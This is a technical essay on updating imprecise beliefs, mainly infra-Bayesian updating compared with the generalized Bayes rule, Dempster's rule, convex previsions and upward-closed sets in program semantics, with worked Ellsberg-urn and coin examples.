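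For payoffs in [0,1], the g = 0 functional gives the same values as certainty of red, and the g = 1 functional gives the same values as the single distribution (1/3, 2/3). Both are crisp under the original definition. The functional in the middle row, f(red)/2 + min { f(black), 1/2 }, isn't crisp under either definition. It stops increasing with f(black) once f(black) reaches 1/2.

The choice of g can also decide whether an update exists at all. Take Walley's two fair tosses whose dependence is unknown, and suppose the agent learns that they matched. A match has lower probability 0, so the generalized Bayes rule does not determine an answer, and with g = 0 the denominator of the infra-Bayesian update is 0 as well. With g = 1 the denominator is 1 and the updated functional is

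½ min { f(HH) + f(TT), 2 }.

A bet on two heads is then worth 1/2, the value that seemed natural when the example first came up.

Updating on one event and then on another, with the same g throughout, gives the same result as a single update on both. Kosoy and Appel also allow for observations that are merely more likely in some states than in others. If state x produces the observation with probability ℓ(x), the gamble ⟨f, g⟩ becomes ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g. This is useful on infinite spaces, where infradistributions don't assign values to most bets on sharply defined events, because a continuous ℓ avoids that problem.

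### Updating a mixture of hypotheses

A learner usually starts with several hypotheses h₁, h₂, … and prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … that sum to 1. Its belief state is the mixture Σ ζᵢ hᵢ. Let

Qᵢ = hᵢ⟨1, g⟩ − hᵢ⟨0, g⟩,

which measures how much is at stake on B according to hypothesis i. Kosoy and Appel prove that updating the mixture gives a mixture of the updated hypotheses, with new weights proportional to ζᵢ Qᵢ. The proof is one line. For the mixture, the numerator of the update is Σ ζᵢ (hᵢ⟨f, g⟩ − hᵢ⟨0, g⟩), which equals Σ ζᵢ Qᵢ hᵢ(f | B, g), and the denominator is Σ ζᵢ Qᵢ.

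If each hypothesis is a single distribution, Qᵢ is the probability that distribution assigns to B, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' theorem. If the hypotheses are crisp, Qᵢ is the lower probability of B when g = 0 and the upper probability when g = 1. If Qᵢ = 0, nothing the agent does after B can affect the worst case under that hypothesis, and the update removes the hypothesis.

For example, give equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to a second urn with thirty balls of each colour. "Not yellow" has probability 2/3 in the second urn and anything from 1/3 to 1 in Ellsberg's. With g = 0 the stakes are 1/3 for Ellsberg's urn and 2/3 for the other, so observing "not yellow" lowers the weight on Ellsberg's urn from 1/2 to 1/3. With g = 1 the stakes are 1 and 2/3, so the same observation raises the weight from 1/2 to 3/5.

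The generalized Bayes rule has no theorem of this form. For the same mixture, it gives red a value of 2/5 and black a value of 1/3. For Ellsberg's urn alone, it gives red 1/3 and black 0, and for the other urn alone, it gives both colors 1/2. Getting 2/5 for red requires a weight of 3/5 on Ellsberg's urn, but getting 1/3 for black requires a weight of 1/3. No single set of posterior weights fits both bets, so a learner that uses this rule can't in general summarize what it has learned by giving each hypothesis a posterior weight.

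### Dilation

Conditioning every distribution can make a belief less precise whatever one learns, an effect called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by the philosopher Roger White. You know nothing about whether a proposition X is true, but White knows. He writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "X" showing.

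Before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. After "X" comes up, the coin shows heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. If "not X" comes up instead, the coin shows heads if and only if X is false, and the range is the same.

White objects that someone who knows in advance that they will end up with the range [0, 1] should have that range already. Defenders reply that the range is not the whole belief state. After "X", the probability of heads equals the probability of X, and after "not X" it equals 1 minus the probability of X, so the two observations lead to different sets of distributions that give heads the same range. Defenders also compare the set to a group of people who hold different precise opinions about X. Each person revises their opinion about heads reasonably, and the group ends up divided about heads.

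That seems right as an account of the beliefs, but it doesn't help with decisions. Suppose a maximin agent owns a bet on heads, worth 1/2 before the toss. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the agent values the bet at 0 whichever side it sees, so it would swap the bet for a sure 0.1. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to 0.4 not to look at the coin. By contrast, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent with a single distribution.

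The infra-Bayesian update removes the bad swap but not the dilation. Let q be the probability that X is true, and suppose the agent would also have kept the bet on heads if "not X" had come up. That branch would have paid 1 with probability 1 − q. After "X" comes up, the normalized pairs have mass q on heads, mass 1 − q on tails and constant 1 − q. The value of a gamble is therefore

min { f(heads), f(tails) + 1 }.

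Keeping the bet is worth 1 and the swap is worth 0.1, so the agent keeps the bet. But if the other branch would have paid a fixed amount, the constant is the same for every q and normalization removes it. The updated value of f is then min { f(heads), f(tails) }, which represents complete ignorance, as under the generalized Bayes rule. In that case the agent has no hedge to preserve, and the cautious choice matches its plan.

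### Dempster, Gilboa and Schmeidler, and Machina

Kosoy and Appel's update, which they at first regarded as new, produces a ranking that had already appeared in economics in 1993, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. As Pires describes it in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002), Gilboa and Schmeidler's method fixes one gamble g for the states outside B, and ranks f above f′ after B whenever ⟨f, g⟩ was preferable to ⟨f′, g⟩ before. This is the infra-Bayesian update without the normalization or the pairs. Kosoy has since acknowledged the equivalence and now sees the combination with reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

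Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting g to the best possible prize. An agent that does this treats the news that B happened as a disappointment, which they thought suited a pessimist. With payoffs in [0,1], the best prize is 1. Let ν be the lower probabilities of a crisp h, let A be an event inside B, and write Bᶜ for the complement of B. A bet on A combined with a payoff of 1 outside B is a bet on A ∪ Bᶜ, so the update gives

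ν(A | B) = (ν(A ∪ Bᶜ) − ν(Bᶜ)) / (1 − ν(Bᶜ)).

This is Dempster's rule, the conditioning rule of Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) gives it in this form. The rule is simpler in terms of upper probabilities, where the new upper probability of A is the old one divided by the old upper probability of B.

If ν is 2-monotone and C contains every distribution that dominates it, Dempster's rule is equivalent to keeping only the distributions in C that gave the observation B its highest probability and conditioning those, as in maximum likelihood estimation. This is because the events Bᶜ and A ∪ Bᶜ are nested, so a single distribution in C gives both of them their lowest probability, and that distribution gives B its highest. In the urn example, only p = 2/3 remains, and conditioning gives probability 1/3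 to red and 2/3 to black.

Setting g = 0 gives ν(A)/ν(B) instead. Eichberger and colleagues call this the optimistic rule, and statisticians know it as the geometric rule. An example from Miranda shows how much the rules can differ. Horses a, b and c have lower probabilities 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3 of winning. The lower probability is 0.4 that a or b wins, 0.6 that a or c wins, and 0.7 that b or c wins. The table shows the ranges after one learns that c did not win.

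| Rule | Probability that a won | Probability that b won |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Geometric rule (g = 0) | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| Dempster's rule (g = 1) | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Dempster's rule gives a single distribution here, which lies outside the range that the geometric rule gives. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) finds that the same observation can make a belief more precise under one of these rules and less precise under the other.

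The same paper shows that neither the generalized Bayes rule nor the geometric rule permits any learning from a state of complete ignorance, however strong the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and one has no idea which. After n heads in a row, both rules still give "two-headed" a lower probability of 0, because the set includes the distribution that is certain the coin is fair. With g = 1, the updated functional is

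min { f(two-headed), 2⁻ⁿ f(fair) + 1 − 2⁻ⁿ },

and a bet on "two-headed" is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. That looks like learning, but the mechanism is peculiar. If the coin is fair, it would almost certainly have produced a tail and the payoff of 1 by now, so the fair coin is hardly a bad case for the agent, whatever it does after n heads.

According to Wang (2003), Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that the updated preferences can come from a Choquet integral only if g is the best or the worst possible payoff. In the urn example with g = 1/2, raising the payoff on black from 0 to 1/2 increases the value of the updated functional, but raising it further has no effect. No Choquet integral has both properties. Economists who wanted to keep using Choquet integrals therefore had a reason to consider only the two extreme values of g, whereas Kosoy and Appel's pairs cover every g.

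Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended earlier the broader idea that an outcome one might have had still counts after one has missed it. Critics had said that people who depart from expected utility, even when they know the probabilities, would abandon their own plans. Machina's answer, as *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarizes it, is that later preferences should be conditional on the risks already borne, which makes planned and actual choices coincide. Missed outcomes don't affect an expected-utility maximizer's choice, since they add the same amount to every remaining option. For a maximin agent, however, they can change which distribution is worst, and the constant in an a-measure represents exactly this contribution.

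### Does consistency require more than a credal set?

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the constant with a small game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

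| Says on heads | Says on tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the coin lands heads, conditioning leaves the agent as unsure between the two environments as before, because both made heads equally likely. Either answer now has a worst case of 0. Before the flip, however, the plans for both outcomes had different worst cases. If the agent would have said "tails" on tails, it should say "tails" now, because that plan has a worst case of 0.5 rather than 0.25. If it would have said "heads" on tails, it should say "heads" now, because that plan has a worst case of 0.25 rather than 0. The right answer depends on what the agent would have said on tails, but the conditioned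 distributions contain no information about that branch.

One can turn this into an argument that credal sets are not enough. It has four premises:

1. The agent starts with a credal set and ranks plans by their lower expectation.
2. After an observation, it ranks its remaining options in the same order as the corresponding plans.
3. Premise 2 applies to every credal set, every off-event payoff and every observation with positive lower probability.
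4. The new ranking again comes from lower expectations over some credal set.

The urn with a payoff of 1/2 on yellow shows that the four premises are inconsistent. Consider three options that pay nothing on red and 0, 1/2 or 1 on black. As plans, they have lower expectations 0, 1/3 and 1/3, so by premise 2, after "not yellow" the second must be better than the first and exactly as good as the third. But a lower expectation over a credal set is positively homogeneous, so the third is then worth twice as much as the second. They can be equal only if both are worth 0, in which case the second is no better than the first. So no credal set gives the required ranking, whatever rule produced it.

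Kosoy and Appel give up premise 4. The argument provides no reason to drop that premise rather than another, and each of the others has critics.

One can give up premise 3 by using Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets. Lower expectations over such a set follow the semidirect product formula, so improving a plan's value after an observation can never make the whole plan worse, and the generalized Bayes rule is dynamically consistent. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) point out that this lets one solve such models backwards, one step at a time, by dynamic programming.

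However, most sets are not rectangular. To make the urn rectangular for the announcement "yellow" or "not yellow", we must let the probability of "not yellow" range from 1/3 to 1 and, separately, let red's share of that probability range from 1/3 to 1. The lower probability of red then falls from 1/3 to 1/9, even though we know that thirty of the ninety balls are red, and that of black-or-yellow falls from 2/3 to 0. The agent now prefers the bet that includes red in both of Ellsberg's choices, before and after the announcement. Its preferences are consistent because the larger set omits the information that made black-or-yellow attractive.

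An agent can also do without an updated ranking by choosing a complete plan at the start, using the original credal set, and then carrying it out. Infra-Bayesian agents already choose among whole policies, so in principle this requires nothing new of them, and premise 4 doesn't apply. Their update itself depends on such a plan, because the agent has to know g, and g includes what it would have done in the branches it did not reach, as the coin game shows. The agent still has to plan ahead, but the pairs let it reconsider the rest of a plan without going back to the start, because one number per measure summarizes everything that might have happened elsewhere.

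Hanany and Klibanoff weaken premise 2. They require only that the plan the agent chose remain at least as good as the available plans that agree with it outside B. This is a much weaker requirement than preserving the whole ranking, and credal sets can satisfy it. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules condition some of the distributions and discard the rest. In the urn example, when yellow pays 1 and the agent plans to choose black, it is enough to keep the distributions with p ≥ 1/3, under which black is at least as likely as red. When yellow pays 0 and the agent plans to choose red, the agent keeps those with p ≤ 1/3.

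The two sets share the distribution with p = 1/3, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that it cannot be used in both cases once there is a third option. Suppose the agent can also choose a sure 0.6 if the ball is not yellow. The best plans are the same as before, but after the announcement the agent must now give its chosen colour a probability of at least 0.6. That requires p ≥ 1/2 when yellow pays 1 and p ≤ 2/9 when it pays 0. The posterior beliefs therefore have to depend on the options that were available as well as on the payoff for yellow. The infra-Bayesian update depends only on the payoff, which makes it simpler to use, though the result is no longer a credal set. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends Hanany and Klibanoff's approach to several other models of ambiguity aversion.

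The most basic objection is to premise 2. The announcement gives the same information about the balls whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1, so it is unclear why it should lead to different beliefs. In decision theory, consequentialism is the view that a decision maker should ignore the history that led to the present choice (Hill 2020, *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*). For consequentialists, the generalized Bayes rule is the natural choice, and they accept the occasional reversal. Pires defends the rule on the ground that a cautious person would not discard a distribution without being sure that it is false, but concedes that keeping distributions that made the observation very unlikely can look extreme.

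Pires also proves that the rule satisfies a consistency condition of its own. If f is exactly as good as a sure μ after B, then before the observation, f on B together with μ elsewhere must be exactly as good as a sure μ. In symbols,

h⟨f, μ⟩ = μ,

which is the generalized Bayes rule with μ added to both sides. When every distribution gives B positive probability, Pires shows that, given the usual axioms for maximin preferences, this condition holds only if the agent conditions every distribution. The equation also pinpoints the source of the reversal. Each gamble is in effect paired with an off-event payoff equal to its own conditional value, which is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black. When the agent then compares the two bets, it is comparing plans that differ on yellow as well, and the plan it made did not.

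The objection has less force if one does not read the updated infradistribution as a belief about the balls. Its values of 1/3 and 2/3 for red and black, or 1 and 0, are scores for the remaining options, given what the agent stood to gain if the observation had been different. The belief can still be recovered by dividing the masses (1/3, p) or (1, 3p) by their totals. Both cases give the same set of conditional distributions, the one that the generalized Bayes rule produces. This works only in the unrestricted version. With payoffs limited to [0,1], upper completion makes all but one of those pairs redundant, and the evidence about the balls can no longer be separated from the payoffs. An agent that can avoid the reversal in some other way, for instance by leaving red and black unranked when the distributions disagree about them, does not need to mix evidence with payoffs.

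## What the constant term and upper completion add

Updating a crisp infradistribution usually produces one that is not crisp, so Kosoy and Appel needed more belief states than Walley's theory provides. They wrote in 2020 that dynamically consistent updating requires going beyond the crisp case. *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, a 2003 paper by Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig, had already done so by attaching constants to probability distributions, although Kosoy and Appel wrote that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have gone that far. Pelessoni and Vicig used the constants to model risk aversion and repair inconsistent prices, not to keep track of missed payoffs.

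### Convex previsions

Coherence tests every combination in which a person makes some purchases and sells at most one gamble at its buying price. Pelessoni and Vicig test fewer combinations. The person sells one unit of a gamble f₀, and the stakes sᵢ ≥ 0 of the purchases must add up to 1. A lower prevision L is convex if no such combination loses money in every state:

sup over x of { Σ sᵢ [fᵢ(x) − L(fᵢ)] − [f₀(x) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

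The name refers to the stakes, which are the weights of a convex combination. As a functional, a convex lower prevision is concave. On a linear space that contains the constants, L is convex exactly when it satisfies three axioms:

1. L(f + c) = L(f) + c for every constant c;
2. if f ≤ g in every state, then L(f) ≤ L(g);
3. L(qf + (1 − q)g) ≥ q L(f) + (1 − q) L(g), for q from 0 to 1.

Coherent lower previsions satisfy all three, but the axioms do not imply positive homogeneity or fix the price of the zero gamble. If L(0) is positive, the person pays for nothing and incurs a sure loss. Pelessoni and Vicig show that a convex prevision incurs a sure loss only in this case. They call L centered if L(0) = 0. The price of a gamble then lies between its lowest and highest payoffs, and the price per unit cannot rise with the stake, so L(af) ≤ aL(f) for a > 1. This suits financial markets, where someone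 who has to sell a large holding at once may get less per unit than for a small one.

Centered convexity is closer to coherence than its definition suggests. Pelessoni and Vicig show in *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement* that a centered convex prevision also passes the test when the purchases have a total stake below 1, since the person can make up the difference by buying the zero gamble at price 0. Coherence therefore rules out only one further kind of loss, in which the person sells one gamble and buys others with a larger total stake.

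Limiting the stakes also makes it possible to correct prices that natural extension cannot correct. The convex natural extension uses the same packages of gambles as natural extension, but with stakes that add up to 1. It is finite whenever the person has priced finitely many gambles, even if the prices incur a sure loss. For example, someone who prices bets on red, black and yellow at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would pay 1.1 in total for a sure payment of 1. A third of each bet costs 1.1/3 and pays exactly 1/3, so the convex natural extension gives the zero gamble a value of 1/30. Subtracting 1/30 from each price gives 11/30, 11/30 and 8/30, which add up to 1. According to *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, the value of the zero gamble is always the smallest uniform reduction that removes the sure loss.

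Infra-Bayesian normalization performs the same subtraction. It then divides by h(1) − h(0), which has no effect here because this difference is 1 for any functional that satisfies the first axiom.

### A constant for each distribution

The generalized envelope theorem states that L is convex if and only if there are a set of finitely additive probabilities P and a number α(P) for each of them such that

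L(f) = min { E_P(f) + α(P) } for every f in K,

with the minimum taken over the set. L is centered if and only if the smallest α(P) is also 0. If every α(P) is 0, the formula is the one in the lower envelope theorem, and L is coherent.

The proof finds a suitable pair for each gamble f₀. It assigns each difference f − f₀ the price L(f) − L(f₀). Convexity means exactly that these prices avoid sure loss, because the stakes in its definition add up to 1. Some probability P therefore satisfies E_P(f − f₀) ≥ L(f) − L(f₀) for every f. Let α(P) = L(f₀) − E_P(f₀). Then E_P(f) + α(P) ≥ L(f) for every f, with equality at f₀. If L is centered, setting f = 0 shows that α(P) ≥ 0, and choosing f₀ = 0 gives a probability with α(P) = 0.

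A larger constant makes a distribution matter less, which is easy to get backwards. Pelessoni and Vicig describe an assessor who consults several experts, subtracts something from the estimates of those they distrust, and takes the lowest result. This gives a convex prevision, but the subtraction makes the distrusted experts more likely to determine the price. Adding a constant would reduce their influence. Pelessoni and Vicig do not defend the practice and say only that people sometimes adopt such models.

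The paper also collects every compatible pair in a single set:

M(L) = { (Q, r) : E_Q(f) + r ≥ L(f) for every f in K }.

This set is upper complete, because if it contains (Q, r), it also contains (Q, r + c) for every c ≥ 0. It is also closed and convex, because each gamble imposes one linear inequality on Q and r. The formula is the infra-Bayesian duality formula with the total mass fixed at 1, and it was published seventeen years before the infra-Bayesian version.

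On the continuous gambles over a compact metric space, the centered convex previsions are exactly the C-additive infradistributions. A C-additive infradistribution satisfies the three axioms and has h(0) = 0 by definition. Conversely, suppose L satisfies the axioms and L(0) = 0. The first axiom gives L(1) = L(0) + 1 = 1. Lipschitz continuity and compact almost-support follow as for crisp infradistributions. The two sets of pairs agree once we replace each finitely additive probability with its Riesz–Markov measure. On other Polish spaces, compact almost-support is again an extra requirement.

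Convex risk measures in finance and variational preferences in economics have essentially the same form, with the constant acting as a penalty on each distribution.

For an example with two states s and t, let

h(f) = min { f(s), f(t) + 1/2 }.

For a distribution that gives s probability q, the smallest possible constant is the largest value of h(f) − q f(s) − (1 − q) f(t). With d = f(s) − f(t), this expression equals min { d, 1/2 } − qd, whose largest value is (1 − q)/2, reached at d = 1/2. M(h) therefore consists of the pairs whose constant r satisfies r ≥ (1 − q)/2. The smallest constant is 0 for the distribution that puts all its probability on s, and 1/2 for the one that puts it all on t.

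Now consider a bet that pays its stake on s and nothing on t.

| Stake | Value under h | Value per unit of stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Up to a stake of 1/2, the person prices the bet as if s were certain. Any further stake adds nothing to the price, so homogeneity fails. These prices are incoherent, because someone who pays almost 1/2 for a stake of 1/2 could buy it twice and should then pay almost 1 for a stake of 1. That argument sets two purchases against one sale, and centered convexity does not test such combinations.

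### Conditioning with called-off bets

*Uncertainty modelling and conditioning with convex imprecise previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2005) extends the theory to conditional prices. It keeps Walley's interpretation of a conditional price as the price of a deal that can lapse, which leads to the generalized Bayes rule even without coherence.

To see why, let μ = L(f | B) be the conditional price and ν the price of the gamble 1_B (f − μ). Buying f for μ on condition that B happens pays 1_B (f − μ). Selling this gamble for ν cancels the payoff and leaves the person with ν in every state, so ν must not be negative. Reversing both transactions leaves −ν, so ν must not be positive. Hence ν = 0, which is the generalized Bayes rule. The argument compares only one purchase with one sale, so it does not require full coherence. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig,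 2016) shows that the rule holds for "2-convex" previsions, which need only pass tests of this kind and need not be concave.

The rule determines what happens to the constants. Under a distribution P with constant α(P), the called-off purchase of f for μ has the value

P(B) (E_P(f | B) − μ) + α(P),

which is 0 when μ = E_P(f | B) + α(P)/P(B). If every P gives B positive probability, taking the lowest such price yields

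L(f | B) = inf { E_P(f | B) + α(P)/P(B) }.

Pelessoni and Vicig prove that this formula gives a convex conditional prevision whenever it is finite. The formula rescales each distribution by its own P(B), which returns the total mass to 1 and gives a larger constant to distributions that made the observation unlikely. If some distributions give B probability 0, the general theorem is harder to use because the set to minimize over depends on the gamble and the event.

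The infra-Bayesian update instead adds the expected off-event payoff to each constant and divides all the pairs by the same number. Suppose the sixty undisclosed balls in Ellsberg's urn are either all black, with constant 0, or all yellow, with constant 1/10. Then

h(f) = min { f(red)/3 + (2/3) f(black), f(red)/3 + (2/3) f(yellow) + 1/10 }.

Someone announces that the ball is not yellow, an event with probability 1 in the all-black urn and 1/3 in the all-yellow urn. Each pair in the table has the form (mass on red, mass on black; constant).

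| Rule | Pair from the all-black urn | Pair from the all-yellow urn | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex conditioning | (1/3, 2/3; 0) | (1, 0; 3/10) | 1/3 | 3/10 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays 0 | (10/13, 20/13; 0) | (10/13, 0; 3/13) | 10/13 | 3/13 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays 1 | (1/3, 2/3; 0) | (1/3, 0; 23/30) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to choose black, because the lower value of that plan is 2/3, while that of choosing red is 1/3. Under convex conditioning, it then switches to red. The constant triples from 1/10 to 3/10, regardless of what a yellow ball pays. The infra-Bayesian constant is 23/30 because it includes the 2/3 that the agent expected from yellow balls, and the agent keeps to its plan.

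Pelessoni and Vicig's rule therefore has the same planning problems as the generalized Bayes rule for credal sets, which is its special case with all constants equal to 0. Dilation can also still occur. *Envelope Theorems and Dilation with Convex Conditional Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2005) considers both dilation and the measurement of conditional risks.

Choosing different constants would not solve the planning problem as long as every total mass stays at 1. In the original urn with a payoff of 1/2 on yellow, the infra-Bayesian update gave the functional f(red)/2 + min { f(black), 1/2 }. Under this functional, a gamble that pays 0 on red and 1/2 on black is worth 1/2, the same as a sure payment of 1/3. If 1/2 is added to every payoff, the gamble is worth 3/4, while the sure payment, now 5/6, is worth 11/12. A C-additive functional would keep the two equal, because adding the same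 constant to both would change their values by the same amount. Therefore, no centered convex prevision can represent the planned ranking.

### When a set needs upper completion

Credal sets need no upper completion because no probability distribution dominates another. If E_Q(f) ≥ E_P(f) for every gamble f, applying the inequality to −f gives the reverse inequality, so Q = P. With payoffs limited to [0,1], the same argument works with 1 − f in place of −f.

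Constants change this, because (P, 0.7) has a higher value than (P, 0.5) for both f and −f. Different closed convex sets of pairs can therefore represent the same belief state, and the function α in the generalized envelope theorem need not be unique.

A standard form could keep only the smallest constant for each distribution. Upper completion also keeps all the larger constants, so for a C-additive infradistribution it produces the region on and above the graph of the smallest-constant function. Both forms contain the same information, but the larger sets are easier to combine. Suppose one belief state assigns a distribution P a smallest constant of 0.1 and another assigns it 0.2. The supremum of the two should give P a constant of at least 0.2, and intersecting the upper-complete sets does this. If each set contained only its smallest constants, P would not appear in the intersection.

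Allowing the total mass to vary creates no further redundancy in the unrestricted version, where upper completion only raises constants. But if every payoff must be nonnegative, a measure with more mass everywhere gives at least as high a value. Computer scientists who study the meaning of programs work with such payoffs, and their sets are upward-closed for this reason.

### Upward-closed sets in program semantics

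A program may contain random choices, with known probabilities, and nondeterministic choices, about which nothing is known. Its worst-case behaviour is then a minimum over a set of measures. *Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) uses "prevision", a term adapted from Walley, for functionals that describe such programs. Its gambles are lower semicontinuous functions with values from 0 to infinity. A prevision must be positively homogeneous and preserve the limits of increasing families of gambles.

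The superlinear previsions, which are also superadditive, describe worst-case choice. The sets that represent them are nonempty, convex, compact and upward-closed ("saturated"), so a set that contains a measure also contains every measure that gives each open event at least as much mass. The measures can have total mass other than 1, and a mass below 1 can describe a program that sometimes runs forever.

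In this setting one probability distribution can dominate another. Suppose a program has two states, "running" and "halted", and the only open events are the impossible event, the certain event and "halted". A lower semicontinuous gamble must then have at least as high a value on "halted" as on "running". Every permitted gamble therefore has at least as high an expected value when "halted" has probability 0.7 as when it has probability 0.5, so an upward-closed set that contains the 0.5 distribution also contains the 0.7 distribution. The earlier proof that distributions cannot dominate each other fails here because −f and 1 − f are usually not permitted gambles.

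Goubault-Larrecq then studies previsions that need be neither superadditive nor subadditive, and proves that every prevision is an infimum of sublinear ones and, under mild conditions on the space, a supremum of superlinear ones. For example, the median of a gamble's payoffs on three states is homogeneous, and it equals both the largest of the three minimums over pairs of states and the smallest of the three maximums. It is not superadditive, because the gambles (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) each have median 1 and so does their sum, (1, 2, 1). It is not subadditive either, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have median 0 but their sum has median 1.

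Goubault-Larrecq generalizes Walley's theory by dropping concavity, whereas Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism keeps concavity and drops homogeneity. Goubault-Larrecq keeps homogeneity, which leaves no role for a constant term, so the sets used in program semantics contain only measures.

### What updating requires

Pelessoni and Vicig let the constant vary but fix the total mass at 1, and program semantics lets the mass vary but has no constants. The cash-subadditive risk measures that Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli introduced in finance in 2009 are a partial precedent for varying both. They combine penalties with total masses of at most 1, whereas the infra-Bayesian update can also produce masses above 1.

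Diffractor and Vanessa let the total mass vary because their update first restricts each distribution to the observed event without rescaling it. The remaining mass is the probability that the distribution gave the event, and rescaling to 1 would erase it. The expected payoff from outcomes outside the event is then added to the constant term.

For some off-event payoffs g, one of the two numbers is enough. Starting from a crisp belief state, updating with g = 0 produces only measures without constants, and updating with g = 1 produces only pairs with λ + b = 1. Other values of g can require both numbers, as in the original urn example, where the payoff on yellow was 1/2.

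Kosoy and Appel prove that updating any infradistribution gives another infradistribution, for every g, as long as normalization is possible. A much smaller class that included the crisp belief states would not have this property, because every infradistribution generated by finitely many pairs (mᵢ, bᵢ) is the update of a crisp one, as the following construction shows.

1. Add two states, u and v, and let B be the event that neither occurs. The off-event payoff is 0 on u and 1 on v.
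2. Choose a number k > 0 small enough that k(λᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ 1 for every pair.
3. For each pair, define a probability distribution that has the measure k mᵢ on the original states, gives v probability kbᵢ, and gives u whatever remains.

The gamble that pays f on B and g elsewhere has expected value k(mᵢ(f) + bᵢ) under the i-th distribution. The lowest of these values is k h(f), where h is the functional of the original infradistribution. Since h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, normalization divides this by k, which gives h(f).

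The normalized casino functional, min { (4/3)E(f), (2/3)E(f) + 1/3 }, shows how this works. With k = 3/4, the first distribution always tosses the coin. The second tosses it with probability 1/2 and gives u and v probability 1/4 each. Before the update, the lowest expected value is

min { E(f), E(f)/2 + 1/4 }.

A guaranteed 1 on the coin has value 3/4, and dividing by 3/4 gives the casino functional. The total mass of 4/3 therefore comes from scaling ordinary probabilities by a common factor.

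The full definition includes some infradistributions that no crisp belief state can produce by updating. On a single state, let h(x) = log₂(1 + x) for x ≥ 0, and extend it below 0 as a straight line with the slope it has at 0. Then h meets all the conditions, but its minimal points have arbitrarily large constants, because h grows without limit while its slope falls towards 0. Updating a crisp belief state with a bounded g produces only bounded constants at the minimal points, because those constants come from expected values of g.

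## Buying prices and guaranteed values

Walley derived his axioms from the prices at which a person would buy gambles. After an infra-Bayesian agent updates, the values it assigns to gambles no longer satisfy those axioms, and in general they are not buying prices. An agent that bought gambles at these values could be certain to lose money. The updated values rank the ways of continuing a plan, and they depend on maximin in a way that Walley's prices do not.

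### Values that are too low or too high to pay

When a yellow ball pays 1, updating the urn on "not yellow" gives the functional f(red)/3 + (2/3) min { f(black), 1 }, which gives a sure payment of 2 the value 4/3. This would be a foolish buying price, because a buyer who used it would miss a profit whenever the payment was on sale for between 4/3 and 2, but the buyer could not lose money.

Values can also be too high. Suppose there are three states, and the belief state consists of the distributions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) and all their mixtures. The agent observes that the state is 1. It would have received nothing in state 2 and 1/2 in state 3. Since only one state remains, every gamble is now a sure payment x. Before the observation, a plan that pays x in state 1 had the lower expectation

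min { 0.8x, 0.2x + 0.4 }.

This is 0 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1, so normalization divides by 0.6 and gives

h(x) = min { 4x/3, x/3 + 2/3 }.

A sure 0.5 therefore has the value 2/3. Someone who took this for a buying price would pay 0.6 for a sure 0.5 and lose 0.1. The loss comes from a single purchase, not from combining bets that are acceptable only separately. The same problem arises in the urn example when yellow pays 1/2, because the updated functional then gives a sure 0.5 the value 3/4.

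On a finite space, the guaranteed values h(f), read as buying prices, avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution P satisfies E_P(f) ≥ h(f) for every gamble f. By the duality formula, this is equivalent to the infradistribution containing the pair (P, 0), which has total mass 1 and constant 0. Every homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz infradistribution contains such a pair. Updating a crisp belief state therefore never produces a sure loss when the off-event payoff g is 0 or 1, but it can with other payoffs.

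Every infradistribution avoids unbounded sure loss, a weaker condition defined in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*. The condition holds when lowering every price by some fixed amount would remove any sure loss. Normalization guarantees one pair with total mass at least 1 and another with total mass at most 1, so some mixture of the two has total mass exactly 1. The price reduction needed is the smallest constant in any pair with total mass 1. In the three-state example it is 2/9, which is also the most anyone could lose on a single purchase at these prices.

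### What the values measure

The updated value of f is a position on a scale that runs from receiving 0 after the observation to receiving 1. Let Q again be the amount at stake on B, h⟨1, g⟩ − h⟨0, g⟩. Rearranging the definition of the update gives

h⟨f, g⟩ = h⟨0, g⟩ + Q h(f | B, g).

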